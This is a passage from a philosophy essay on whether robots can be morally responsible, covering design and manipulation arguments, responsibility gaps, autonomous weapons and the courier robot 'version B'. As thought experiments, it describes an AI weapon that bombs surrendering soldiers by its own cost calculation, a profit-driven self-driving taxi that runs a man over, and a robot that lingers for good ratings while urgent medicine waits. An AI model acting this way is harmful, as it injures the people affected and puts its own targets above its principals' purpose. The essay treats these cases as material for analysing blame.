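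The third step is doubtful for many robots, because a reward function can belong to the training process rather than to the robot. When training ends, the engineers may stop scoring, and the robot keeps whatever dispositions the scoring produced, which may not match the reward function. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, which is partly why people like sex, but many people now use contraception. Similarly, version B might have come to care about people's needs rather than about points.

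Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that version B got its values from a process someone else ran, before it could do anything about them. That is true, but the conclusion then depends on whether version B can shed the values it got in training. This may vary from robot to robot, and we can't infer it from the fact that every learning robot starts with a goal.

Hakli and Mäkelä's own example of shedding values is a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's beliefs and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he valued and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine a robot changing like this, for instance by getting bored with factory work and taking up maths.

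We can easily imagine a robot changing its values, but it would be hard to tell whether it had done so or had only found a new way to pursue its original goal. The same doubt can arise about the mercenary. Perhaps he always disliked cruelty but was slow to admit that his work was cruel. If so, he gave up most of his values partly because of one he kept, and we would still say that he had changed his life for himself.

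### Companies and manipulated people

Hakli and Mäkelä developed this argument by comparing robots with organised groups. A group's members set its purpose and its way of making decisions, so even when the group criticises its own conduct, it does so from a standpoint they created. It also acts only through its members, who remain in control of what they do. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore think it would be unfair to hold the group itself responsible.

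Only part of this carries over to robots. A robot can eventually act without its makers, so the case against robots being responsible has to rest on their history. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, also reject the idea that a person and a machine could form a hybrid agent in which the machine is partly responsible. They argue that robots can't be even partly responsible if they can't be moral agents.

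Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, agrees with them about robots but not about groups. He first distinguishes limiting what people can do from controlling what they want. Suppose Max secretly arranges things so that Yusuf can only do things that hurt Zoe. If Yusuf wants to hurt her anyway, and decides to empty her bank account rather than spread rumours about her, he may still be responsible. But suppose Max secretly alters Yusuf's mind so that Yusuf can only form intentions to hurt Zoe. Yusuf then does what he wants and feels free, but Courtenage thinks he isn't responsible. Robert Kane calls this kind of manipulation covert nonconstraining control.

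Courtenage argues that designers do to a machine what Max did to Yusuf's mind. They build it to achieve a goal of their own, and to be confident that it will, they determine what it will want and how it will choose. If they left it free to want something else, they would have failed as designers.

A company also has a design, set out in its founding documents. Courtenage thinks this doesn't excuse the company, because manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and a company's values depend partly on those of its members, whose wills the founders didn't design. A board may adopt an environmental policy because its members care about rivers. A machine has users and engineers, but they aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make it free.

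If Courtenage is right that manipulation has to be total to be an excuse, having human members may not be the only way to escape total manipulation. After five years of deliveries, version B might have values shaped largely by patients, cyclists and accidents that its makers never thought of. Courtenage would answer that it learned from all of them in the way it was designed to learn. He makes a similar argument about machines that rewrite their own code. Such a machine would judge each proposed change by the standards of its original design, so it could never become independent of that design.

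People can't judge their values independently of their starting point either. A woman who rejects her parents' religion as unfair may have learned from them what fairness is. She could never revise her values if doing so required a standpoint that nobody gave her.

Courtenage takes more seriously the possibility that a design might have too little influence on a machine to remove its responsibility. For example, engineers might tell a robot only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from happy people. He compares this with Garnett's view that people can be free enough to be responsible despite the influence of others, such as their teachers. There may be a similar threshold for machines, though Courtenage doesn't say where it would be.

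A goal's vagueness may not be the best measure of a weak design. If the brainwashers had made Beth care only about "excellence", she would have had more ways to pursue her goal than she does as a philosopher, but no more power to question it.

### Nobody chooses their own upbringing

The usual reply to the argument from design is that people don't choose their genes, their parents or their first school. If a human courier can be responsible despite this, it isn't clear why a robot's design should excuse the robot. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they object only to certain kinds of outside cause. In their view, a person can be autonomous even in a deterministic world if her choices come from her own authentic values.

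Gudmunsen points out in the thesis that this doesn't answer the objection. Most critics agree that a person shaped by outside causes can still be free. They want to know why engineering would take away that freedom when upbringing doesn't.

Hakli and Mäkelä make this harder to answer by adding that a compelled value doesn't have to come from an agent. If nature can compel values too, a newborn baby seems to have compelled values, since she wants milk and warmth, didn't arrange to want them and can't stop. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that people later gain some control over such drives, as monks do when they fast. But then the important difference between people and robots would be what they can do about the values they start with, not where those values came from.

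A robot might also be thought to lack responsibility because its engineers aimed at a particular result, but parents may do that too. Suppose a couple make their four-year-old practise the violin for three hours a day because they want her to be a soloist. If she sabotages a rival's audition at thirty, few people would accept her parents' plans as an excuse. But her parents had much less control than engineers have. They couldn't set her character directly, and she had friends, other teachers and many chances to refuse. Gudmunsen thinks that someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth is probably not responsible for many of her actions. A robot whose makers control everything it learns from is more like this person than like the violinist.

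A designer may also do wrong without removing the agent's responsibility. The philosophers Bartek Chomanski and Maciej Musiał discuss artificial people whose makers have given them an overwhelming desire to serve humans. Chomanski thinks making such servants is manipulative because it leaves them only one career they could realistically choose. But neither philosopher thinks this desire must take away the servants' autonomy. Similarly, the violinist's parents may have treated her badly, but she can still be to blame for what she did to her rival.

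### Ernie and Plum

In a later story by Mele, a being called Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out what kind of fertilised egg would lead to it, assembles one atom by atom, and places it in a woman called Mary. The egg grows into Ernie, who has ideal self-control. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully about what to do, decides on the act Diana wanted, and does it.

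Derk Pereboom tells four stories about a man called Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. In each story, Plum can generally take moral reasons into account and doesn't act on an irresistible desire. What differs is why he reasons as he does:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate his brain around the time of the killing.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that this would lead him to kill White.
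3. His family and community trained him strictly to reason this way.
4. He grew up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first story, and that no change between stories is big enough to make him responsible. It shouldn't matter, for example, whether the scientists programmed him a few seconds or forty years before the killing. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth story either. Anyone who thinks ordinary people can be responsible in a deterministic world has to say either where in the series Plum becomes responsible or that he was responsible from the start.

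Harry Frankfurt's theory implies that an agent designed by others could be responsible from the start, because responsibility depends on how the agent's desires fit together now. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of their desires to act on. An addict who takes a drug but wishes the craving didn't move him acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Another addict might be glad to be moved by his craving, and so identify with it. Beth identifies with her love of work, so she can be as responsible for her new life as Ann is for hers. Frankfurt, whom Gudmunsen quotes, says that what counts is what we are, "rather than the history of our development".

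This theory has the advantage that we don't need to investigate people's childhoods before we judge them. But brainwashers could install desires about desires as well as ordinary ones. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that Beth would be responsible for how she lives on the morning after the brainwashers finish.

For John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the process by which a responsible agent decides what to do must respond to reasons and also be the agent's own. An agent comes to own the process by taking responsibility for it. She has to see that her choices affect the world, accept that others can fairly praise or blame her for them, and base both beliefs on evidence. Children usually get this evidence by seeing what their actions do and how people react.

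Beth has never taken responsibility for the way of deciding that the brainwashers gave her, so on this view she isn't responsible for what it produces. Ernie grew up with his, and Fischer thinks that he is responsible. Fischer says the same about Plum in the second story, where the scientists programmed him at the beginning of his life. Fischer can treat the first two stories differently because in the second, Plum has used the time between the programming and the killing to make his way of reasoning his own. The amount of time doesn't matter in itself.

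Mele's comments on Ernie are awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on his history condition. He says that people who think responsibility is compatible with determinism should see Ernie as free and responsible. In a deterministic world, he thinks, there is no significant difference for them between how Ernie's egg came to exist and how a normal one does. So Mele doesn't expect compatibilists like Hakli and Mäkelä to excuse an agent just because someone designed it. His remarks about Ernie and the devil's creature are consistent if the creature's problem is that, unlike Ernie, it can't shed its values.

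### Whose action is the source?

In the thesis, Gudmunsen looks for a condition that would excuse Ernie without excusing everybody else. Gudmunsen starts from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a causal source, which is the earlier factor that has the strongest and most reliable connection with an action. When a woman travels home, the source is normally her own decision. She would have taken a bus if the trains had stopped running, and she would have stayed where she was if she had decided to stay. But the source of Ernie's action is Diana's decision. If circumstances had been different, she would have built a different egg to get the same result.

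Gudmunsen adds that only another agent's action can take away an agent's autonomy in this way. Gudmunsen bases this on an example from Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The driver is still responsible even if the pothole is the causal source of the crash. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that an agent doesn't act autonomously if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does.

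On this view, engineers usually take away a robot's autonomy, but parents don't usually take away a child's, because chance and evolution determine the child's genes and no single influence dominates her later choices. Gudmunsen concludes that no robot made by the usual methods of machine learning has the autonomy that responsibility requires. Choosing a robot's desires at random from a list wouldn't help, because somebody would have written the list. But a machine that evolved might be autonomous if the people who set up the process didn't control the outcome too closely.

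The main theories disagree about the brainwashed Beth and Ernie, as the table shows. The table is based on the assumptions that all three people have the mental abilities that responsibility requires, and that Diana planned everything Ernie does, not just one act.

| | Beth | Ernie | Someone with an ordinary upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Fischer | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
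| Gudmunsen's thesis | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Pereboom | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible if determinism is true |

Suppose that instead of being brainwashed, Beth passes through a freak electrical field that changes her brain in exactly the same way. Mele thinks this would take away her autonomy just as the brainwashing did. Gudmunsen's condition implies that it wouldn't, because no other agent was involved, and Gudmunsen accepts this strange result.

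That is hard to believe, because in both stories Beth wakes up with values that have nothing to do with anything she thought or did before. It would also mean that version B couldn't be responsible for helping the cyclist if its concern for injured people came from engineers, but might be if the same concern came from a power surge.

If a man hires a killer, both can be fully responsible for the death. So although we may be more willing to excuse Beth when we can blame a dean instead, the dean's guilt doesn't show that she is innocent. And even if no one were to blame for changing her values, the new ones might still not be her own.

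### What version B would need

Gudmunsen (2025) has since defended a more hopeful view in *Designing responsible agents*, arguing that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, but that some theories constrain their designers much more severely than others. We can see how much the constraints vary by asking what each theory would require of version B.

Frankfurt's theory would be the easiest to satisfy. Besides its concern for people's needs, Version B would need desires about its own desires. For example, it might notice that it was tempted to drive on because a late delivery would hurt its ratings, and want not to be influenced by ratings. If it then acted on the concern it identified with, it wouldn't matter that engineers had installed both desires. In principle, the robot could be responsible from its first day of operation.

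On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the engineers couldn't make version B responsible just by building it. They could give it a way of deciding that responds to reasons, but the robot would have to come to own it. It would need to see what its stops do for cyclists and what its delays do to patients, hear complaints, and find that some of them are fair. The engineers couldn't just program it to believe that it was responsible, because Fischer and Ravizza require the belief to be based on evidence, partly to rule out people in whom someone has artificially produced it. A large software update might also leave version B, like Beth, with a new way of deciding that it had not yet made its own.

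Under Mele's condition, version B's power to revise its values matters most. Suppose training gave it a strong preference for customers who pay for express delivery, and a nurse points out that poorer patients are waiting in pain as a result. If version B can come to see the preference as unfair and can weaken it, the preference is sheddable. But if the manufacturer has switched off the robot's learning, it might agree with the nurse and still weigh deliveries as before. The preference would then be compelled, even if the robot had argued well against it.

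The robot might get around this by leaving itself a note to check each day whether it was favouring express customers, or by asking its makers to retrain it. The gambler who goes to a therapist also relies on help. Mele requires only that an agent be able to create conditions in which it could shed the value, so asking for retraining might be enough if the robot's makers could be relied on to agree. If they could refuse, they would decide whether version B kept the value.

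Requiring version B to be able to give up every value it has would be unreasonable. A woman who could never make herself indifferent to a screaming child isn't less responsible for rescuing one. If version B could never give up its concern for people's needs, that alone shouldn't count against it either. It matters more whether version B could question how it applies that concern, and whether its makers have protected some other value from criticism. If they had fixed only the preference for express customers, version B might lack responsibility for decisions that came from that preference but not for stopping to help the cyclist. Michael McKenna draws a similar distinction between local manipulation, which affects an agent's choices only in certain circumstances, and global manipulation, which alters its whole way of making decisions.

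The engineers' aim would also matter. If they staged ten thousand bicycle accidents and adjusted version B until it stopped at every one, its stop would be much like the act that Diana planned for Ernie. If they taught it about many kinds of need, and it worked out for itself that the cyclist couldn't wait and the patient could, they would have given it the concern but not the decision. Parents contribute to their children's choices similarly. According to Gudmunsen's thesis, the engineers would still be the source if their design explained the decision better than anything in the robot did. But on the theories of Frankfurt, Fischer and Mele, being designed would not prevent version B from being responsible.

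We can't tell from the story whether version B meets these conditions, and its manufacturer would have a reason to make sure it didn't. Courtenage observes that people who build a machine want to be confident it will do its job. If version B could reconsider how much a stranger's injury matters, it might decide that the injury matters less than its makers thought. Parents take the same risk with every child, but a manufacturer would take it with thousands of copies of the same robot at once.

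## When no human controls a robot, who is responsible for what it does?

Suppose that while version B of the courier is helping the cyclist, the patient has a seizure that her medicine would have prevented, and she spends a month in hospital. She wants to know who is to blame. Nobody was steering the robot. Its designers never told it to stop for this cyclist, and the pharmacy that sent it out expected it to arrive on time. If the robot isn't a moral agent, it isn't to blame either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems due although we can't fairly blame anyone.

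### Machines that learn on the job

The name comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that it is unjust to blame people for what they can't control. The instructions for an ordinary machine tell the user what it will do, which gives her control over it. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally do that. Sometimes nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. If a technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, and his signals take twenty minutes to arrive, we don't blame him when it falls into a hole.

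Matthias thinks learning machines make such cases much more common. One of his examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer's program worked properly, but the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. It could learn only by trying things that might not work, so some mistakes were unavoidable. Matthias concludes that we can't justly hold the manufacturer responsible for the delay. He doesn't ask whether the lift could be responsible, because he takes the gap to concern human responsibility. He also thinks we can't do without such machines, so we need a new way to deal with the harm they cause.

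The weak step is concluding that the manufacturer isn't responsible for this mistake because it couldn't predict it. Matthias admits in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. In another footnote, he says statistics about how well most lifts perform don't help settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors.

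But statistics often do help. Suppose a company tests a robot courier on 10,000 urgent deliveries, and it arrives dangerously late on 40 of them. If the company then sends it on another 1,000, it should expect the robot to endanger about four patients. Not knowing which four is a poor excuse. Using the robot might still be the right decision if human couriers would have endangered nine patients in every thousand. But the company is responsible for that decision, which it can make without predicting any particular delay.

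In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) give a stronger version of the worry about prediction. Engineers start training a neural network from random numbers and feed it data in random batches, so it could end up as any of a vast number of networks. Søgaard and Stamatiou imagine such a network filtering spam and blocking an email that says a child has tested positive for HIV. The parents never see it, and the child dies without treatment. They argue that nobody can separate a network's foreseeable mistakes from its unforeseeable ones, so its developers must be responsible for all of them or none. They think people face the same problem with the consequences of their own actions, and therefore that technology hasn't created any special gap in responsibility.

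However, developers seem to have more than these two options. They can foresee that the filter will block some important messages, even if they don't know which ones. We can blame them for not trying to reduce the number, or for not telling users to check their spam folders. But we needn't blame them for the mistakes that remain if they did everything we could reasonably ask.

Søgaard and Stamatiou also discuss what they call the Flipside Argument, which says that developers who profit from a network's successes should take the blame for its failures. This is a good reason to make developers pay for the damage but a weaker reason to blame them, since a pensioner who owns shares in the company also profits and may never have heard of the network.

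### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft under the control of an AI system that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. This isn't a malfunction. The system knows that they want to surrender, and perhaps calculates that guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and we can't tell their families who killed them and why. He considers three candidates:

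1. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
2. The commanding officer is responsible when an ordinary shell lands in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.
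3. The machine is not responsible, because a responsible agent must be one that we could punish, and punishment has to make the offender suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He doesn't think keeping a human in the loop would solve the problem for long. Battles are getting faster, enemies can jam communications, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

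The first step of Sparrow's argument mainly moves responsibility to the officer. He says that if the makers have given clear warning, the people who send the weapon into battle anyway take over the responsibility. The comparison with parents also understates the programmers' responsibility, because a company can refuse to sell a weapon, or recall it, while parents can't stop an adult child from leaving home.

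The second step relies on Sparrow's claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This isn't true of people, since a man who hires a killer is to blame for the murder even though the killer acts freely. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also weakens his claim. He says that children in an army make their own decisions but aren't fully responsible for them, and that when they kill civilians, no one is responsible for the deaths. But an officer who gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village seems about as guilty as anyone could be. Sparrow could say that she is to blame only for sending the boy and not for the deaths, but that is hard to accept when the danger of such deaths made it wrong to send him.

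Sparrow's argument is more convincing if the officer had good reason to trust the weapon. If it had never attacked a surrendering soldier in half a million simulated battles, and she used it only as the manual allowed, it would be unfair to call her a war criminal when it bombed the prisoners. But Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war. He objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. A weapon that goes wrong once in many years of careful use may be more like the lost rover on Mars. But if it really chose to kill the prisoners, we have to ask whether the weapon itself was responsible.

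In the third step, Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity. We would also have to feel that we had wronged the robot if we later found that it was innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier, and there would be little point in sending it instead.

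In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and argues that there are reasons to punish robots. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) notes that we also punish corporations with fines, although corporations are unlikely to respond in the way Sparrow requires. Sparrow could answer that fining a company is only a way of influencing the people in it.

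A better objection is that someone might be responsible without being able to suffer. Suppose a brain injury leaves a man unable to suffer but doesn't affect his judgement, and he later poisons his brother for an inheritance. If Sparrow is right about punishment, we couldn't punish him, but it would be strange to conclude that he wasn't responsible for the murder. The ability to suffer may affect what we should do to wrongdoers more than whether they did wrong.

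### Three things that responsibility can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because philosophers use "responsible" in different senses. *Owning Decisions* follows Gary Watson and David Shoemaker in distinguishing three:

- Attributability: the act expresses the agent's character, or what it cares about.
- Answerability: we can properly ask the agent to justify the act.
- Accountability: we can properly blame or punish the agent for the act. This normally requires that the agent knew what it was doing and had control over it.

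Here "accountable" means open to sanction, as it does for Sparrow. Floridi and Sanders used the word in a much weaker sense, in which a robot only has to be the source of something good or bad. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses and not another. For example, a free-will sceptic may think a bully's behaviour shows how cruel he is, and still deny that he or anyone else deserves punishment.

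Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some realistic AI systems can be responsible in the first sense. They imagine a taxi driver called Travis, who cares only about profit. In a dark, narrow lane he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit, makes the same calculation in the same situation and also runs the man over. Travis is ruthless because he doesn't care about right and wrong, which they take to mean that he has no basic desire for what is right or good. Tesber has no such desire either, so they conclude that it is as blameworthy as Travis in this sense.

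They use "blame" to mean only judging an agent badly and disapproving of what it did, without anger or resentment. They think it can be useful to blame Tesber even if nobody can have a moral conversation with it, because blaming it shows other people that we don't accept what it did.

Comparing Tesber with Travis may be too hasty. A cat that kills a robin has desires but no desire to do right, yet we wouldn't call it ruthless in the way Travis is. Travis could have treated the man's life as a reason to stop. If Tesber can't treat anything except profit as a reason, its actions mostly reflect on the people who gave it that goal. Version B is a better candidate because it weighs people's needs. If it kept giving too little weight to patients it couldn't see, that might be a flaw in its own values.

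To be responsible in the second sense, a robot would have to be able to answer for what it did, which takes more than giving every dissatisfied customer the same apology. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* discusses how people work out who is responsible by demanding reasons. Version A has no reasons to offer. Version B could tell the patient that it thought her medicine could wait, but this would count as answering her only if the explanation were true and the robot could see that its reason was a bad one if she showed it why.

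In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that being responsible means answering to other people and regarding them as human beings, not data points. She thinks years of work on the responsibility gap in war haven't resolved it in a way that takes this seriously. On her view, an army that publishes an accurate log of a weapon's decisions hasn't necessarily answered to the families of the people the weapon killed.

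Accountability is the hardest kind of responsibility for a robot to achieve. A fine would not punish version B unless it had money and wanted to spend it. Retraining could improve its behaviour, but that alone would not make it a punishment, just as repairing a lorry's brakes does not punish the lorry. If robots ever become responsible, there may be a time when we can properly criticise them and ask them for reasons but can't properly punish them.

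### Is good behaviour enough?

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks the usual standards for moral responsibility are too high even for people. On this view, a robot would be morally responsible if it could reliably behave as moral norms require, whatever its reasons.

Gogoshin bases this on how praise and blame work in practice. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, so he keeps his next promise. He may care no more about promises than before and just want to avoid the sting. We can't observe his reasons directly, and we rarely ask people for their reasons when they behave well. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame train people to behave well but don't directly make them more responsive to moral reasons. If good behavior is all we require of human members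 of the moral community, we shouldn't require more of robots.

A robot like this would be similar to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices for the sake of his business. Gogoshin accepts that the robot wouldn't be morally autonomous in Kant's sense. But we often care about motives when we blame people. The friend would be hurt in a different way if he learned that the man had wanted to humiliate him. Gogoshin replies that we judge other people's motives from very limited evidence. That means we will often be wrong about motives, but not that we are judging only behaviour.

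The account also has an odd consequence. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible, so a man who has defrauded pensioners for years might be less responsible for his latest fraud than an honest woman would be for her first. Similarly, a courier robot would count as responsible if it almost never harmed anyone but not if it often did, even though the more harmful robot's victims are the ones who most need somebody to blame.

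Gogoshin admits that robots couldn't feel guilt or be forgiven, and that blaming them could create a "blame vacuum" and turn them into scapegoats. If a robot killed many people, we would try to hold the humans behind it responsible. Gogoshin answers that an agent can be responsible even when expressing blame would be inappropriate. For example, it might be cruel to reproach a dying woman for an old lie. But we could have reproached her when she was well, whereas Gogoshin allows that it might never be appropriate to blame a robot. "Responsible" then means something closer to "reliable". Knowing that a courier is reliable is useful, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the patient's month in hospital.

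### Responsibility for letting a machine loose

The most common alternative is to hold people responsible for building or using a machine whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks illustrate this with a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to avoid a crash, but he is indirectly to blame for it because he could have decided not to drive. A person can also be indirectly to blame for what happens to someone else, as when somebody sabotages a stranger's car. In the same way, engineers who tested a self-driving car carelessly can be to blame for a crash years later and a thousand miles away.

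Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is what they call a control gap. A machine has one if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to respond to moral reasons, and a machine falls short if it poses morally unacceptable risks to other people. A 200-kilogram robot courier that drives on pavements but can't distinguish a toddler from a shopping bag exposes people to an unacceptable risk even if it never hits anyone. The people who design, make and regulate it therefore have a duty to close the gap. They could improve its software, limit its speed, keep it away from schools, or give a human real control over it.

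Giving a human control works only if she can use it. If a dispatcher had to approve 300 decisions an hour, she would have twelve seconds for each and would probably approve nearly everything. People may also trust a machine too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how, in 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains didn't challenge the *Vincennes* because they thought its advanced Aegis defence system had given its crew better information.

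### Sharing responsibility

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any single person.

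Many of the people involved with Therac-25 could have acted differently, so there were too many candidates for blame, even though the case can look like a responsibility gap. Therac-25 didn't learn or choose anything, so the problem of many hands can arise without machine autonomy.

Schulzke gives Sparrow a similar answer in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. He argues that we can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon by looking at the military chain of command. The general who decided to use the weapon, the officer who chose where to send it and the technician who skipped an inspection may each be responsible for different things.

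People can share responsibility without each having less of it. If three men push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each of them is fully guilty of murder. Compensation does have to be divided, because the total is fixed. A court could order the maker of a robot to pay £20,000 of a patient's £30,000 costs and the pharmacy to pay the rest, but this wouldn't mean that the maker was exactly twice as guilty as the pharmacy.

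Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give the victims' families someone to question, and a general would probably want to see the robot's test results before accepting it. But agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make a person guilty of it. A mother who pays for the window her son broke has taken responsibility for the cost, but she didn't break the window. The proposal is therefore better for ensuring that somebody answers for a robot than for finding out who did wrong.

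### Is there really a gap?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone. There can't be a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone after all.

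This argument works against their definition, but there are other definitions. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow us to assign and how much we strongly feel someone should bear. Such a mismatch is coherent because our intuitions could be wrong. For example, the patient may be certain that someone is to blame for her seizure when it was just bad luck.

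Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why our intuitions about blame might mislead us. When a machine does something terrible, we imagine a human adult doing it and feel that someone must deserve as much blame as that adult would. They think a young child is often a better comparison. If a two-year-old releases a handbrake and the car rolls into a neighbour, he is too young to blame, and we don't feel that someone else must be blamed in his place. We ask who left him alone in the car, and if nobody was careless, we call it an accident.

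Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't think they are always bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that we should sometimes welcome them. In a tragic choice, every option goes against some important moral consideration, and people who have to choose may suffer for years afterwards. If two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, letting a machine choose could spare a doctor that suffering. This may be a benefit, but the hospital would still have to decide how the machine should choose, and it would be responsible for that decision. The patients' relatives might also feel that somebody ought to find such a choice hard.

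*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and divides it into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Roughly, the first is about knowing who is responsible, and the second is about whether the right people have control. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. If version B keeps no record of why it stopped, investigators may be unable to tell whether a designer or a pharmacist made the crucial mistake, and better records would help. If the pharmacy can't call the robot back when a patient gets worse, a radio link might help her, but better records won't.

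### When makers blame their machines

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to avoid responsibility. He thinks we then forget that they built it as a tool and have their own, often commercial, interests. Even common terms like "learning" and "hallucinating" make these systems sound human.

The warning is fair, because a company that wants to avoid blame has an obvious reason to talk about its robot's decisions instead of its own. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that morality has no such loophole, because people who set up a machine to do wrong so that they can escape blame are indirectly to blame for doing so. They are right, but Wasserziehr's worry remains, because a company can still avoid blame if customers and judges believe the loophole exists.

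Losing control of a machine doesn't make the machine responsible. Both the excuse and the fear of it often depend on the opposite idea, that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so the robot must gain whatever the makers lose, and the reverse. When a lorry's brakes fail on a hill, the driver loses control of where it goes, but the lorry is no more responsible than it was before. Likewise, a courier robot that nobody can stop remotely is no closer to being a moral agent than one with a stop button, because cutting its radio link doesn't help it meet the conditions for moral agency.

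Even if a robot did meet them, that wouldn't automatically excuse its makers either. If a bus company hires a driver it knows is drunk most mornings and he crashes, both are to blame, and the company can't defend itself by pointing out that he is an adult with free will. We could therefore hold a robot responsible for a bad choice and still blame its makers, who might prefer that we blame only the robot.

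### The late medicine

Who is to blame for the patient's seizure depends on what went wrong. The table gives five variations of the story. In each, version B stops for the cyclist and the patient ends up in hospital. In the last column, we assume for the sake of argument that version B is a moral agent.

| What happened | The designers | The pharmacy | Version B, if it is a moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
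| A pharmacist carelessly marked urgent medicine as "can wait" | Not to blame | To blame | Excused, because it was misinformed |
| The designers hid test results showing that the robot often underestimates urgency | To blame | Not to blame | Excused, unless it could have noticed the fault |
| The designers gave a clear warning about urgent deliveries, and the pharmacy ignored it to save money | Not to blame, if a warning was enough | To blame | Excused, unless it could have noticed the fault |
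| Everyone took reasonable care, but the robot judged the case badly | Not to blame | Not to blame | Possibly to blame |
| The cyclist would have bled to death without help | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame, because stopping was right |

In the first three cases, people are to blame whether or not the robot is a moral agent. If it isn't one, we only have to delete the last column. The third case also depends on how likely the designers thought customers were to ignore the warning. If they knew that most pharmacies used the robot for urgent medicine anyway, printing the warning on page 40 of the manual may not have been enough.

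The fourth case is the only one that might be a responsibility gap. If version B isn't a moral agent, nobody is to blame, just as nobody would be if a healthy human courier had fainted on the way. The patient can still reasonably ask for an explanation, help with her costs and a promise that the engineers will look for the fault. The pharmacy and the designers can give her all of these without being guilty of anything, but they will be to blame if they refuse.

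If version B is a moral agent, it still might not be to blame in the fourth case. The cyclist may have looked badly hurt, and a careful human courier might have made the same mistake. We would have more reason to blame the robot if it knew that the medicine was urgent and that an ambulance had already arrived, but stayed with the cyclist because bystanders were filming and it wanted good ratings. We would then also have to reconsider whether the designers had taken reasonable care. If they had trained the robot to want good ratings, they might share the blame, as a manager might if he paid human couriers a bonus for every flattering video.

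## Do people already treat robots as making moral choices?

People in several experiments have blamed robots, as Stuart and Kneer (2021) point out in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, although many philosophers think doing so is absurd. In these experiments, people usually read a short story about a machine and rate how free, responsible or blameworthy it is.

### Sal and the wallet

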